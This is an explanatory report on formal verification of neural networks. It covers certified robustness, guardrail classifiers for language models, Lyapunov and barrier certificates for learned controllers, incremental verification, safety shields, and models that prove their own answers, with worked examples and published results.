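Certified accuracy is hard to interpret when the verifier runs out of time. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image, and for the first CIFAR-10 network it timed out on 6.58% of the images. If the network's answers on all of those images are in fact robust, its true share of robust answers is about 72.6%. A wider version of the network had better ordinary accuracy, 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%, with timeouts on 14.33% of the images. Its true share could be as high as 74.6%, so the proofs obtained so far don't show which network is more robust.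 An engineer who needs a guarantee would still have to choose the narrower network, because its certified accuracy is higher.

Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks reached the 1,000-second time limit, and those checks alone used about 35 days of computing. The method also certifies one test image at a time, and a camera in use will produce images outside the test set. Someone could run the verifier on each new image, but a robot that has to react within a fraction of a second cannot wait a quarter of an hour for the result. Certified accuracy on the test set is then a statistical estimate of how often future images could be certified, even though each proof is exact.

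### Why language models are harder

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each with a long list of numbers called an embedding. Robustness proofs rely on small continuous neighbourhoods around an input. In a language model, these exist only among the embeddings because, unlike a colour value in an image, which can move from 100 to 101, a token can't be changed slightly.

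A verifier can still define a neighbourhood around a word's embedding. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes several earlier methods for certifying robustness within such a neighbourhood. POPQORN finds robustness certificates for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Cert-RNN improves on its bounds by tracking how different values depend on one another, and DeepT extends such certificates to larger transformers. But almost every point near a word's embedding corresponds to no word, and a harmless rewording can have embeddings that are far away. Robustness to small numerical changes may therefore be weak evidence of robustness to the changes people make when they write.

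Listing the allowed rewordings avoids this problem, but the list can be too long to test. If every word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable synonyms, there are $6^{20}$ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Testing them all at a million per second would take over a century. When the list is short, testing every item on it is a proof. If a model always gives the same output for the same prompt, running it on 1,000 prompts shows whether its outputs for those prompts have any given checkable property, but not whether its outputs for other prompts do.

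The sentence problems in the competition come from a set called safeNLP, which uses two collections of sentences, one about whether the user is talking to a machine and the other about medical queries to chatbots. For each sentence in the relevant class, the designers made variants by changing letters and words and by having a language model called Vicuna rephrase the whole sentence. They used another language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn the variants into embeddings, then drew the smallest box containing all the embeddings. The task is to prove that a small classifier puts every point in the box in the right class.

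Such a classifier could act as a guardrail, a filter that screens messages before they reach a larger model. The proof covers infinitely many points, including every variant the designers generated. But it applies only to the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not to Sentence-BERT or the larger model behind the filter. A user may also write a variant whose embedding falls outside the box. The guarantee for real users therefore assumes that the box built from the generated variants also contains the embeddings of the sentences people will write.

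α,β-CROWN refuted robustness in 662 of the problems (61%) by finding a misclassified point, even though the classifiers had been specially trained to be robust on these boxes. But some of those points may correspond to no sentence, so no user could exploit them. Others might correspond to a sentence with a different meaning that the classifier is right to put in the other class. A smaller box would exclude more of these irrelevant points, but also more real rewordings. A verifier cannot choose the best box because the choice depends on what sentences mean.

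### The gap in scale

Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of more than 40 of the graphics processors that most teams used. A verifier also needs memory for the bounds on each unit and for the values it tunes.

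Vorobyov and Ilyushin ease the shortage of memory by spreading the calculation across several graphics processors. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* instead breaks the problem into a sequence of smaller ones for an existing verifier to solve. Each part of a network comes with an assumption about the values it receives and a guarantee about the values it passes on. If the guarantee for one part implies the assumption for the next, the separate proofs combine into a proof about the whole network. The verifier never has to hold all the parts in memory at once, but it has to find suitable assumptions. If an assumption allows too wide a range of values, it may be impossible to prove a useful guarantee for the next part.

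More memory would let a verifier load a bigger network, but it would not by itself reduce the number of undecided units. As the VGG16 results show, some properties of an enormous network might still be provable if the allowed inputs barely differ. A proof that a particular language model gives the same next token when one embedding changes slightly could become practical well before a proof about all prompts on a subject. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of ten tokens.

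A language model produces an answer one token at a time, running the network again for each token, so a 300-token answer requires 300 runs. Developers often have the program choose each token partly at random, and one different token can change everything that follows. A proof about a whole answer would therefore have to account for every sequence of tokens the model might produce, unless some argument made this unnecessary.

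### Properties that nobody can yet write down

The properties in the competition all compare numbers. Local robustness compares the scores of different classes. An output bound keeps a prediction within a range. In one problem set about electrical grids, for example, the predicted power flows and voltages must not violate physical limits by more than a stated amount. Monotonicity requires the output to move in a particular direction as an input increases. For example, a network that estimates how many records a database search will return should not give a lower estimate when the search becomes broader.

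Verifiers accept a growing range of properties. The competition's older file format could not describe a property that involves several runs of the same network, but the version introduced in 2026 can. One new set of properties tested the collision-avoidance networks for monotonicity. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties, even in networks that satisfy many of their original rules. New ways to state properties can therefore reveal new faults in networks that researchers have studied for almost a decade.

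No comparable statement exists for honesty. A formal version would have to identify the claims in a text, specify which are true, and define what it means for a network's weights to represent a claim as true or false. Without that definition, a verifier could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. Narrower requirements are easier. For example, a developer can require a chatbot to output the fixed notice "I am an AI system" whenever a classifier decides that the user has asked whether it is one. That rule is simple to check, but proving that the classifier recognises every way of asking is the same difficult problem as in safeNLP.

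Harmlessness is even harder to specify, because the harm depends on what happens after someone reads the answer. For example, a pharmacist may need to know the lethal dose of a drug, but a poisoner could use the same answer to kill someone. Developers can have another network score answers for harm and try to prove that the score never exceeds a limit. This specification would be precise, but any harmful text that the scoring network rates as safe would satisfy it.

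## How can a learned controller be proved stable?

A controller works in a feedback loop, so an error too small to matter in one step can grow over the next thousand. A proof of stability therefore has to cover an unlimited number of steps. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method that does this by checking a single step.

### A quantity that always falls

Let $x_t$ be the state of the system at step $t$, a list of numbers such as a pendulum's angle and speed. The controller $\pi$ reads the state and outputs a command $u_t = \pi(x_t)$. The plant, which is the engineers' word for the machine under control, then moves to

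$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

A resting point $x^*$ is a state that the system never leaves once there. It is stable if the system stays near $x^*$ whenever it starts close enough, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to $x^*$ over time. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to $x^*$.

A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

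$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(f(x, \pi(x))) < V(x) \ \text{ for all other } x.$$

For example, a marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction whatever path it follows, so we know it will end up at the bottom without having to calculate the path.

Usually $V$ falls only in part of the state space. If it falls at every state where $V(x) < c$, then a system that starts in that region can't leave it, because leaving would require $V$ to rise. The region $\{V(x) < c\}$ then lies inside the region of attraction, as long as it is bounded and $V$ and $f$ are continuous. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) points out that the argument depends on the family of nested regions and the fact that the system stays inside any region it enters, so the actual values of $V$ matter little.

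### A controller with two hidden units

Take a plant with one state variable that moves by $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$. Without control, the state grows by half at every step. The controller is a small ReLU network,

$$u = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1),$$

which equals $-x$ when $x$ is between −1 and 1, and otherwise pushes towards zero with a force of exactly 1. In other words, $u = -\mathrm{clip}(x, -1, 1)$. Real motors have a maximum force too.

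Try $V(x) = x^2$, which falls whenever the next state is closer to zero than the present one. The two units give three cases:

- For $|x| \le 1$, the next state is $1.5x - x = 0.5x$, so $V$ falls by 75%, except at $x = 0$, where it is already zero.
- For $x > 1$, the next state is $1.5x - 1$. This is closer to zero than $x$ exactly when $x < 2$.
- For $x < -1$, the same holds with the signs reversed.

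So $V$ falls exactly when $0 < |x| < 2$, and every starting state in that range returns to zero. From 1.8 the state goes to 1.7, 1.55, 1.325 and 0.99, and is below 0.5 after five steps. At exactly 2 the plant pushes outwards by 1 and the controller pushes back by 1, so the state stays there. From 2.2 the state grows without bound. No other controller with the same maximum force could stabilise a wider range, because when $|x| \ge 2$ even the full force can't bring the state closer to zero.

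The proof is correct for a plant that multiplies the state by 1.5. Suppose the engineers measured this number slightly wrong and it is really 1.6, while the network stays the same. For $x > 1$ the next state is then $1.6x - 1$, which is below $x$ only when $x < 1/0.6$, or about 1.67. A state that starts at 1.8, which was proved safe, now goes to 1.88, 2.01 and 2.21, and passes 3 on the fifth step.

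Engineers can allow for this by proving the property for a range of plants. If the gain $a$ is anywhere from 1.4 to 1.6, then $V$ falls whenever $0 < |x| < 1.66$. The guarantee covers a smaller region but holds despite the measurement error. It still depends on the gain being in that range. At a gain of 2, the region of attraction is only the resting point.

### Learning V by trial and counterexample

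Squaring the state was an easy guess in one dimension. For linear systems a quadratic $V$ always suffices if the system is asymptotically stable, but for nonlinear systems there is no general method of constructing one. Researchers therefore train a neural network to be $V$, often together with the controller, in a loop:

1. Train the networks until the Lyapunov conditions hold at a finite sample of states.
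2. Search for a state outside the sample where $V$ fails to fall.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the sample and train again.
4. If a sound verifier shows that no such state exists, stop.

Training can go wrong in any way it likes without endangering the result, since only the last step has to be trusted.

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, ran this loop on systems that move continuously instead of in steps, so that the third condition becomes $dV/dt < 0$. One of them is

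$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y.$$

The obvious guess, $V = x^2 + y^2$, fails because it rises at a rate of 1,600 at the point (10, 10), which would then be added to the sample. The stretched version $x^2 + 2500y^2$ falls everywhere within 100 of the origin except at the origin itself. Abate and colleagues used a network with two hidden units to find a suitable function, which took three rounds and two counterexamples from the verifier.

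Abate and colleagues then tested four systems with two or three variables, looking only at states with no negative coordinates. Their method verified $V$ out to a distance of between 100 and 1,000 from the resting point, in at most 34 seconds. Two earlier methods with formal checks reached a distance of 1 and timed out beyond it. The loop may keep finding counterexamples forever, so they limited it to 100 rounds. Larger networks for $V$ did not reliably help. On the system above, runs using networks with two hidden layers mostly timed out once the radius reached 100.

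These distances describe where $V$ falls, which can be a much larger area than the region of attraction that $V$ proves. With $V = x^2 + 2500y^2$ and a circle of radius 100, the largest region $\{V < c\}$ that fits inside is an ellipse that reaches 100 along the $x$ axis but only 2 along the $y$ axis, filling 2% of the circle. From (10, 10), which is well inside the circle but outside the ellipse, $x$ climbs to about 8,100 before the system returns to rest. This system does return from every starting point, but checking that $V$ falls inside the circle doesn't prove it.

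### Bigger regions and harder machines

Much of the later progress came from changing the condition the verifier checks. Earlier methods chose a box of states, proved that $V$ falls throughout the box, and then kept the largest region $\{V < c\}$ inside it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, pointed out that this wastes effort on proving that $V$ falls in the corners of the box, which are then discarded. They choose a threshold $\rho$, and the verifier must prove that for every state in the box, either $V(x) \ge \rho$, or $V$ falls by a set fraction and the next state is still in the box. Every state in the box with $V(x) < \rho$ is then in the region of attraction.

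The paper's example has two state variables, both shrinking by 10% per step, with $V$ the squared distance from the origin and a box from −1 to 1 in each direction. The new method certifies the whole box, while the old one certifies only the largest circle that fits inside it, which covers 79% of its area. The gap would widen quickly with more variables. In six dimensions, the ball inside the box fills only 8% of it.

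Yang and colleagues also searched for counterexamples with less computation. Abate and colleagues called the verifier in every round, whereas Yang and colleagues used gradient steps, which nudge a trial state towards a worse violation, and ran the sound verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. Once the calculation includes the physics, α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation and branch and bound much as it does on classifiers.

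Yang and colleagues could then drop the assumption, needed in most earlier work, that the controller knows the exact state. A real drone has to estimate its state from sensors. They trained a second network, an observer, to make the estimate, and treated the estimation error as part of the state, so the proof covers starts at which the estimate is wrong. They describe their results as the first formal guarantees for neural controllers of this kind. The verification problem is larger, as *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) also notes, because the verifier has to handle extra inputs and an extra network. The largest system had eight dimensions.

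| System in Yang and colleagues | What the controller sees | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum balanced upright | Full state | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum balanced upright | Angle only | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor (four-rotor drone) moving in a vertical plane | Full state | 1.1 hours |
| The same quadrotor holding its height | Six lidar distances | 8.9 hours |

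The pendulum's motor could supply only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum out horizontally, while several earlier papers had allowed more than eight times that torque. The clipped controller shows that a weak motor limits what any proof can achieve. The quadrotor results depended on the new question, because with the old one the search kept finding new counterexamples throughout training and the loop never produced a controller worth verifying.

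Yang and colleagues also found a mistake in an earlier verification of a small vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables. The program had missed parts of the box, and a corrected version failed to verify the system. Such errors are easy to make when a proof consists of thousands of separate pieces.

Work since then has mostly improved the method on small systems. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, build $V$ from types of network that are positive away from the resting point by design, so the verifier only has to check that $V$ falls. They found that training a controller and $V$ together from random weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a classical linear one, then fit $V$ to that controller, and then train both together. After certifying a region, they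 use the verifier to try to extend it ring by ring without further training. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a path-following vehicle, the two easiest systems in the table.

Their proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the resting point. $V$ falls by less and less as the system nears that point, and a verifier with slightly loose bounds cannot distinguish a tiny fall from none. For the clipped controller at $x = 0.001$, for example, $V$ falls by less than a millionth. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that leaving out this neighbourhood means they have not proved asymptotic stability. Under further conditions, the system is still guaranteed to get close to rest and stay close, which is enough for many machines. Abate and colleagues could include the neighbourhood because their systems and networks used only polynomials, for which exact methods exist.

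*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports larger verified regions than earlier techniques, but leaves high-dimensional systems to future work. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three state variables. A numerical check suggested that the ball would return to that height from a larger region than the theory guarantees. This is common because a certified region is a lower bound, and the controller may also work from starting points that the proof doesn't cover.

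### Staying out of danger

Stability is about where a system ends up, and safety is often about where it goes on the way. The system that climbs from 10 to 8,100 before settling is asymptotically stable, but if it were a boiler it would have burst. A barrier function $B$ deals with this. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ at every allowed starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ at every unsafe state.
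- If $B(x) \le 0$ now, then $B \le 0$ at the next step.

The system starts on the side where $B$ is not positive and no step takes it across, so it never reaches an unsafe state. If every state beyond 2 in either direction is unsafe, then $B(x) = |x| - 2$ is a barrier function for the clipped controller. It proves safety even for a system that starts at exactly 2 and never returns to rest. Barrier functions depend on the model of the plant just as much as Lyapunov functions do. With the true gain of 1.6, the third condition fails, since a state of 1.8 leads in two steps to 2.01.

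Researchers find barrier functions with the same learn-and-check loop. Engineers can also use the proved set to build a shield that blocks any action that would take the running machine out of the set.

Some disturbances have no useful upper limit. If a gust of wind can be of any strength, even if very strong gusts are rare, no barrier function can guarantee that the drone never crashes. A supermartingale, a quantity that falls on average but may rise on a particular step, gives a probability instead. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses one to prove that a system reaches a target and avoids an unsafe set on the way. Its function $V$ is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, and is at least $\lambda$ (a number above 1) at every unsafe state. Outside the target, wherever $V \le \lambda$,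 $V$ falls on average by at least a fixed amount in the next step.

The probability follows from a short argument. Suppose that a share $p$ of all runs reaches an unsafe state, and stop each of those runs there. Since $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in these runs and never negative in the others, its average over all runs is at least $p\lambda$. But the average started at no more than 1 and could only fall, so $p\lambda \le 1$, and

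$$p \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

$V$ also cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever without becoming negative, so a run that avoids the high values must eventually reach the target. With $\lambda = 100$, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 99%. Žikelić and colleagues proved that the same conditions imply an even smaller chance of failure than earlier work had shown.

This 99% is much stronger than the conformal guarantee of 99% for one random input, because it covers a whole run of any length from any allowed start, even the worst. But it requires a known probability distribution for the disturbances, and the model of Žikelić and colleagues draws each disturbance independently of the last, whereas real gusts come in clusters. If the weather is rougher than the model, the true chance of a crash can be well above 1%, just as a gain of 1.6 made a start at 1.8 unsafe.

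### The competition's two sets of certificate problems

VNN-COMP includes one set of problems about Lyapunov functions and one about safety certificates. Both are tiny by the standards of image recognition.

The α,β-CROWN team designed the Lyapunov set, called LSNC-ReLU. According to Ladner and colleagues, its network has 275 parameters and six inputs, which describe the position, tilt and velocities of a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane. In each of the 80 problems, the verifier must prove the stability conditions for every state in a ring $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, with less than half a minute per problem on average. To keep the problems simple, the designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore applies to a drone that obeys the approximation. Extending it to the original equations would require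 a proved bound on the approximation's error, and extending it to a real drone would also require a bound on the error in the equations.

Yujie Yang of Tsinghua University and colleagues designed the other set, Cersyve. It draws on common control tasks with two to six state variables, and its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Each network combines a learned safety certificate with the controller and the plant. The verifier must show that every state the certificate accepts satisfies the safety constraints, and that the system never moves from an accepted state to a rejected one. These are the second and third conditions for a barrier function. The 2026 competition used 12 Cersyve problems.

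Cersyve's designers say that most other problems in the competition cover a small neighbourhood of one input or part of the input space, whereas a safety certificate has to hold throughout the state space. This is why a network with 275 parameters can be hard to verify here, although verifiers can prove some properties of the far larger VGG16. For a drone, the verifier has to check the network's behaviour over the full range of tilt and speed.

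### Why dimension is the obstacle

Bounds over a large box are loose, so the verifier cuts the box into pieces. If it needs 20 pieces along each axis, a pendulum with two state variables needs $20^2 = 400$ pieces. A quadrotor moving in a plane has six state variables and needs 64 million. A quadrotor that can move and turn in all directions has twelve and would need about $4 \times 10^{15}$. Good verifiers cut finely only where the bounds would otherwise be too loose, so the real growth is slower but still steep. In the table above, the verification time for controllers that receive the full state rises from half a minute in two dimensions to over an hour in six.

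Faster processors help only a little with this growth. If every extra dimension multiplies the work by 20, a machine 400 times as fast can handle only two more dimensions in the same time. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which uses graphics processors to speed up verification considerably, calls high-dimensional verification an open challenge for the whole field. Yang and colleagues used six lidar readings and name camera images, which have thousands of dimensions, as a goal for future work.

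One way to reduce the work is to prove properties of a large machine's parts separately. If each axis is divided into 20 pieces, ten proofs in six dimensions require checking 640 million pieces, while one proof in sixty dimensions requires checking about $10^{78}$. But the parts affect one another, so separate certificates don't always combine into a certificate for the whole machine. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives conditions under which they do.

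Each part has an assumption and a guarantee, as in the method for verifying a large network piece by piece, but for Lyapunov functions both are quantities. The function $V_1$ of the first part need not always fall. It may rise when the surroundings push hard, but only by an amount that the size of the push limits, and without a push it falls. Suppose that two parts affect each other and that their certificates say

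$$\frac{dV_1}{dt} \le -V_1 + 0.5V_2, \qquad \frac{dV_2}{dt} \le -V_2 + 0.5V_1.$$

Adding the two gives $d(V_1 + V_2)/dt \le -0.5(V_1 + V_2)$. The sum decreases, so it is a Lyapunov function for the whole system. Each part loses more through its own stability than it gains from the other.

If both 0.5s are replaced with 2, each part is still stable when the other is at rest, but the bounds sum to $+(V_1 + V_2)$, which permits growth. If both inequalities hold as equations, the two parts do drive each other away from rest forever. Capucci and Myers say there must be enough slack, meaning that some of each part's own tendency to settle must remain after it has offset the effect of the connections. If two engineers each certify a part without agreeing on how strongly the parts may push each other, they have not proved that the combination is stable.

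Their rules cover parts arranged in a chain, side by side or in a feedback loop, and similar rules apply to safety conditions and to systems with random behaviour. But the paper is pure theory, and Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work. There may also be no good way to divide a tightly coupled machine into parts. In a walking robot, for example, every joint affects all the others.

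Žikelić and colleagues had already made the idea work for tasks done in sequence. Their program splits a long task into stages, each with a target to reach and an unsafe set to avoid, and trains a separate controller with its own supermartingale for each stage. They demonstrated it in a simulated nine-room building with random disturbances. The target of each stage is the starting set of the next, so the stages can be chained and their guaranteed probabilities multiplied. Eight stages at 99% each give an overall guarantee of 92%, and fifty would give only 61%. Long tasks therefore need a much stronger guarantee for each stage than a single stage would need on its own.

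## What can be proved about a system that keeps learning or changes itself?

A proof about a network no longer applies after a developer retrains the network, even if the weights change only slightly. For example, the clipped controller $u = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ returns the plant $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$ to rest from any starting state between −2 and 2. If retraining changes the leading constant from 1 to 0.9, a state that starts at −1.9 goes to −1.95, then to −2.025, and continues to move away from 0 without bound.

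Engineers can verify the network again after each update, prove that a separate checker will keep an unverified network safe, or require a proof with every answer or change. Each approach works in some settings but has limits, some practical and some from mathematical logic.

### Verifying again after every update

Running the verifier from scratch after each update is slow and mostly repeats earlier work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a program that reuses some of that work. IVAN keeps the list of branch-and-bound cases it used to verify the old network and starts the new proof from there. It recalculates every bound with the new weights, so a poor list wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

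In the IVAN paper's worked example, a network with four ReLU units, a fresh proof takes nine bound calculations. IVAN reduces this to five by starting from the old proof's five final cases, and to three by also removing splits that did little to tighten the bounds. On real networks, the average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for collision-avoidance networks, and the largest was 43 times. The old cases work best when the weights have changed very little, such as when a developer rounds them to save memory. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents DeepInc, a program that also reuses old proofs. Both programs require the network's structure to stay the same.

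A 3.8-fold speed-up cuts an hour to 16 minutes. This is useful to a company that releases a new version every month, but not to a robot that adjusts its weights several times a second.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do the proof before the update instead. They look for a region of weights that all have the required property, then keep training inside it. For example, we can replace the constant at the front of the clipped controller with $b$. If the state starts between −1.5 and 1.5, it stays there for every $b$ from 0.75 to 1.25. A training program can therefore change $b$ any number of times within these limits without a new proof. If an update would set $b$ to 1.4, the program uses 1.25 instead.

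For a large network, the region is a box with a range for each weight. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues check it with interval arithmetic, letting the weights vary instead of the inputs. Bounding the output for one input takes at most four times as much computation as running the network on it. In their experiments, the property they check is accuracy on tasks the network has already learned, since networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the developer uses next.

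Accuracy on all future inputs can only be estimated from a sample, so this guarantee is statistical. By their formula, if accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples is at least 90% everywhere in the box, then with 99.9% confidence, accuracy on new examples from the same source is at least 84%.

The method does not guarantee that the network can learn anything new, because leaving the weights unchanged counts as a safe update. Interval bounds also get looser with depth, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. In an experiment with ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the researchers retrained only the last layer after the first task. They also found that the biggest boxes were not the most useful, because the search tended to give room to weights that hardly affected the output.

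### Proving the checker instead of the learner

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software while it was running. It has a complex controller that performs well but has not been proved safe, a simple backup controller that has been, and a switch. The switch hands control to the backup before the complex controller can put the machine in a state the backup could not recover from, so only the backup and the switch need to be proved safe.

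A shield applies the same idea to single actions. For the same plant, with the clipped controller as the backup and $|x| < 2$ as the safe set, the shield lets an action through if $|1.5x + u| < 2$ and otherwise uses the backup's action. If the state is 1.2 and the learned controller proposes $u = 0.5$, the next state would be $1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3$, so the shield substitutes the backup's −1, and the state goes to 0.8.

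The proof has two cases. If the shield lets an action through, it has already checked that the next state is in the safe set. If the shield uses the backup, the next state is in the safe set because the backup moves every state in the set closer to zero, or keeps it at zero. A system that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it.

This proof does not depend on the learned controller's weights, so it still holds if the developer retrains the controller every second or replaces it with a random number generator. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) makes the same point about its own shield, which works with any learning algorithm because it only filters the actions. This is much better than having to prove something about each new set of weights.

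But the guarantee has a price:

- **The plant model must be right.** If the true gain is 1.6 and the learner proposes $u = 0.1$ at 1.2, the shield predicts a next state of 1.9 and allows the action. The real next state is 2.02, and the backup cannot bring it back.
- **A safe backup action must exist.** Suppose that nothing bad happens until the state reaches 3. The shield still has to keep it below 2, because from 2.5 even the backup's full force gives 2.75 and then 3.125. A train can brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and wait.
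- **Sensing must be accurate and on time.** If the state is really 1.3 but the sensor reads 1.2, the action $u = 0.1$ again looks safe, and the state goes to 2.05.

The learner must also be unable to rewrite the shield, which depends on the computer that both of them run on.

One way to deal with an uncertain model is to assume the worst. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that has to stop before a certain point. The shield lets the train accelerate only if it could keep accelerating until the next decision and still brake in time. At 20 metres per second, with a decision every second and a maximum acceleration and braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the train must be at least 241 metres from that point to accelerate. If the track's slope is unknown, the shield has to assume the steepest possible descent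 everywhere, so the train will often go slower than necessary.

Feng and colleagues let the shield learn such unknown quantities from noisy measurements while the system runs. As its estimates improve, it allows more actions. Each estimate has a small chance of being wrong, and the shield keeps the total risk within a set limit. The researchers proved that if the plant model has the right form, the chance of the system becoming unsafe is no higher than this limit. In the table of their average results, the fixed shield is the version that doesn't learn, and the score measures how well the system did its task.

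| Simulated task | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 110.7 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 102.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensors | 94.3 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
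| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

With either shield, there were no crashes in training or testing. The shield added at most 15% to the computing time during training. Of the 32 statements to prove, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

In these simulations the model matched the simulated world, so the zeros confirm the theorem but are not evidence that the models fit real trains or aircraft. The risk budget also matters for a system that never stops learning, because the risk adds up. In most of these tasks the budget was one in ten million per episode (one attempt at the task). The total risk is then at most 0.1% over 10,000 episodes, but over ten million episodes the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

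Other recent shields learn more of the model but offer weaker guarantees. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield estimates how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Over 100 repetitions of each experiment, it allowed about as many safety violations in most environments as a shield given the true probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid with slippery tiles and lava. Agents with shields that allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1% had only a few violations. Without a shield, the agent learned to score reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training, so a good score did not show that it was safe.

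Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, doubts that current shields will work in open environments. He objects that they need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, or fully known dynamics, or else don't scale to large problems. In his example, a warehouse delivery robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange suggests that a verifier should keep measuring how well the model fits each part of the world, and treat the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. The proposal is an untested research agenda, but his objection is a good one. A shield makes the learner's weights irrelevant to safety by relying entirely on the model, and a gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI would need a far broader model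 than one for a train.

### A proof with every answer or change

In 1997 George Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, published a scheme called proof-carrying code. A user who wants to run a program from an untrusted source first publishes a safety policy, such as "the program never reads memory outside its own area". The supplier sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy. The user checks the proof with a small checker and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

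If an attacker alters the program in transit, the checker rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program is also safe. The same scheme would work for updates to an AI system. Every new version would have to arrive with its own proof, so none could run on a proof that no longer applied. The difficulty is producing the proofs, as with any large network.

Proving one answer correct is often easier than proving a whole network correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a checker that the answer is correct. People write the checker by hand and prove that it is sound, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with at most a small, known probability, whatever model it is checking. The model itself has only an average success rate, which is the share of typical questions on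 which the checker accepts its answer.

They tested this on greatest common divisors. To show that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, the model supplies the numbers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

$$-1 \times 84 + 3 \times 30 = 6.$$

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. No pair of whole numbers can pass this test for a wrong answer, so the checker never makes a mistake.

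A language-model-style network with 6.3 million parameters learned to do this for pairs of numbers up to 10,000. It was right 99.8% of the time when trained only to give answers. When trained on examples with proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78.3%. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples worked best, with 98.6% of answers correct and 96.0% proved. In about 2.6% of cases, the answer was right but the proof failed, so a user who insisted on proofs would have had to reject a correct answer.

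Retraining can lower the 96%, but it cannot make the checker accept a wrong answer. However, someone has to write a sound checker for each kind of question, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also notes, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task. Such checkers exist for arithmetic but not for questions like whether medical advice is good. Amit and colleagues add that rewarding models for answers that pass a check has since become a common way to train large language models. Users get a guarantee only if the checker also runs on the answers they receive.

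*Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes the most ambitious version of the idea, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, which measures numerically how well it achieves its goal. A proof searcher then looks for a proof that making a given rewrite now gives higher utility than continuing to search, so the machine does not accept a small improvement when it can prove that waiting is better.

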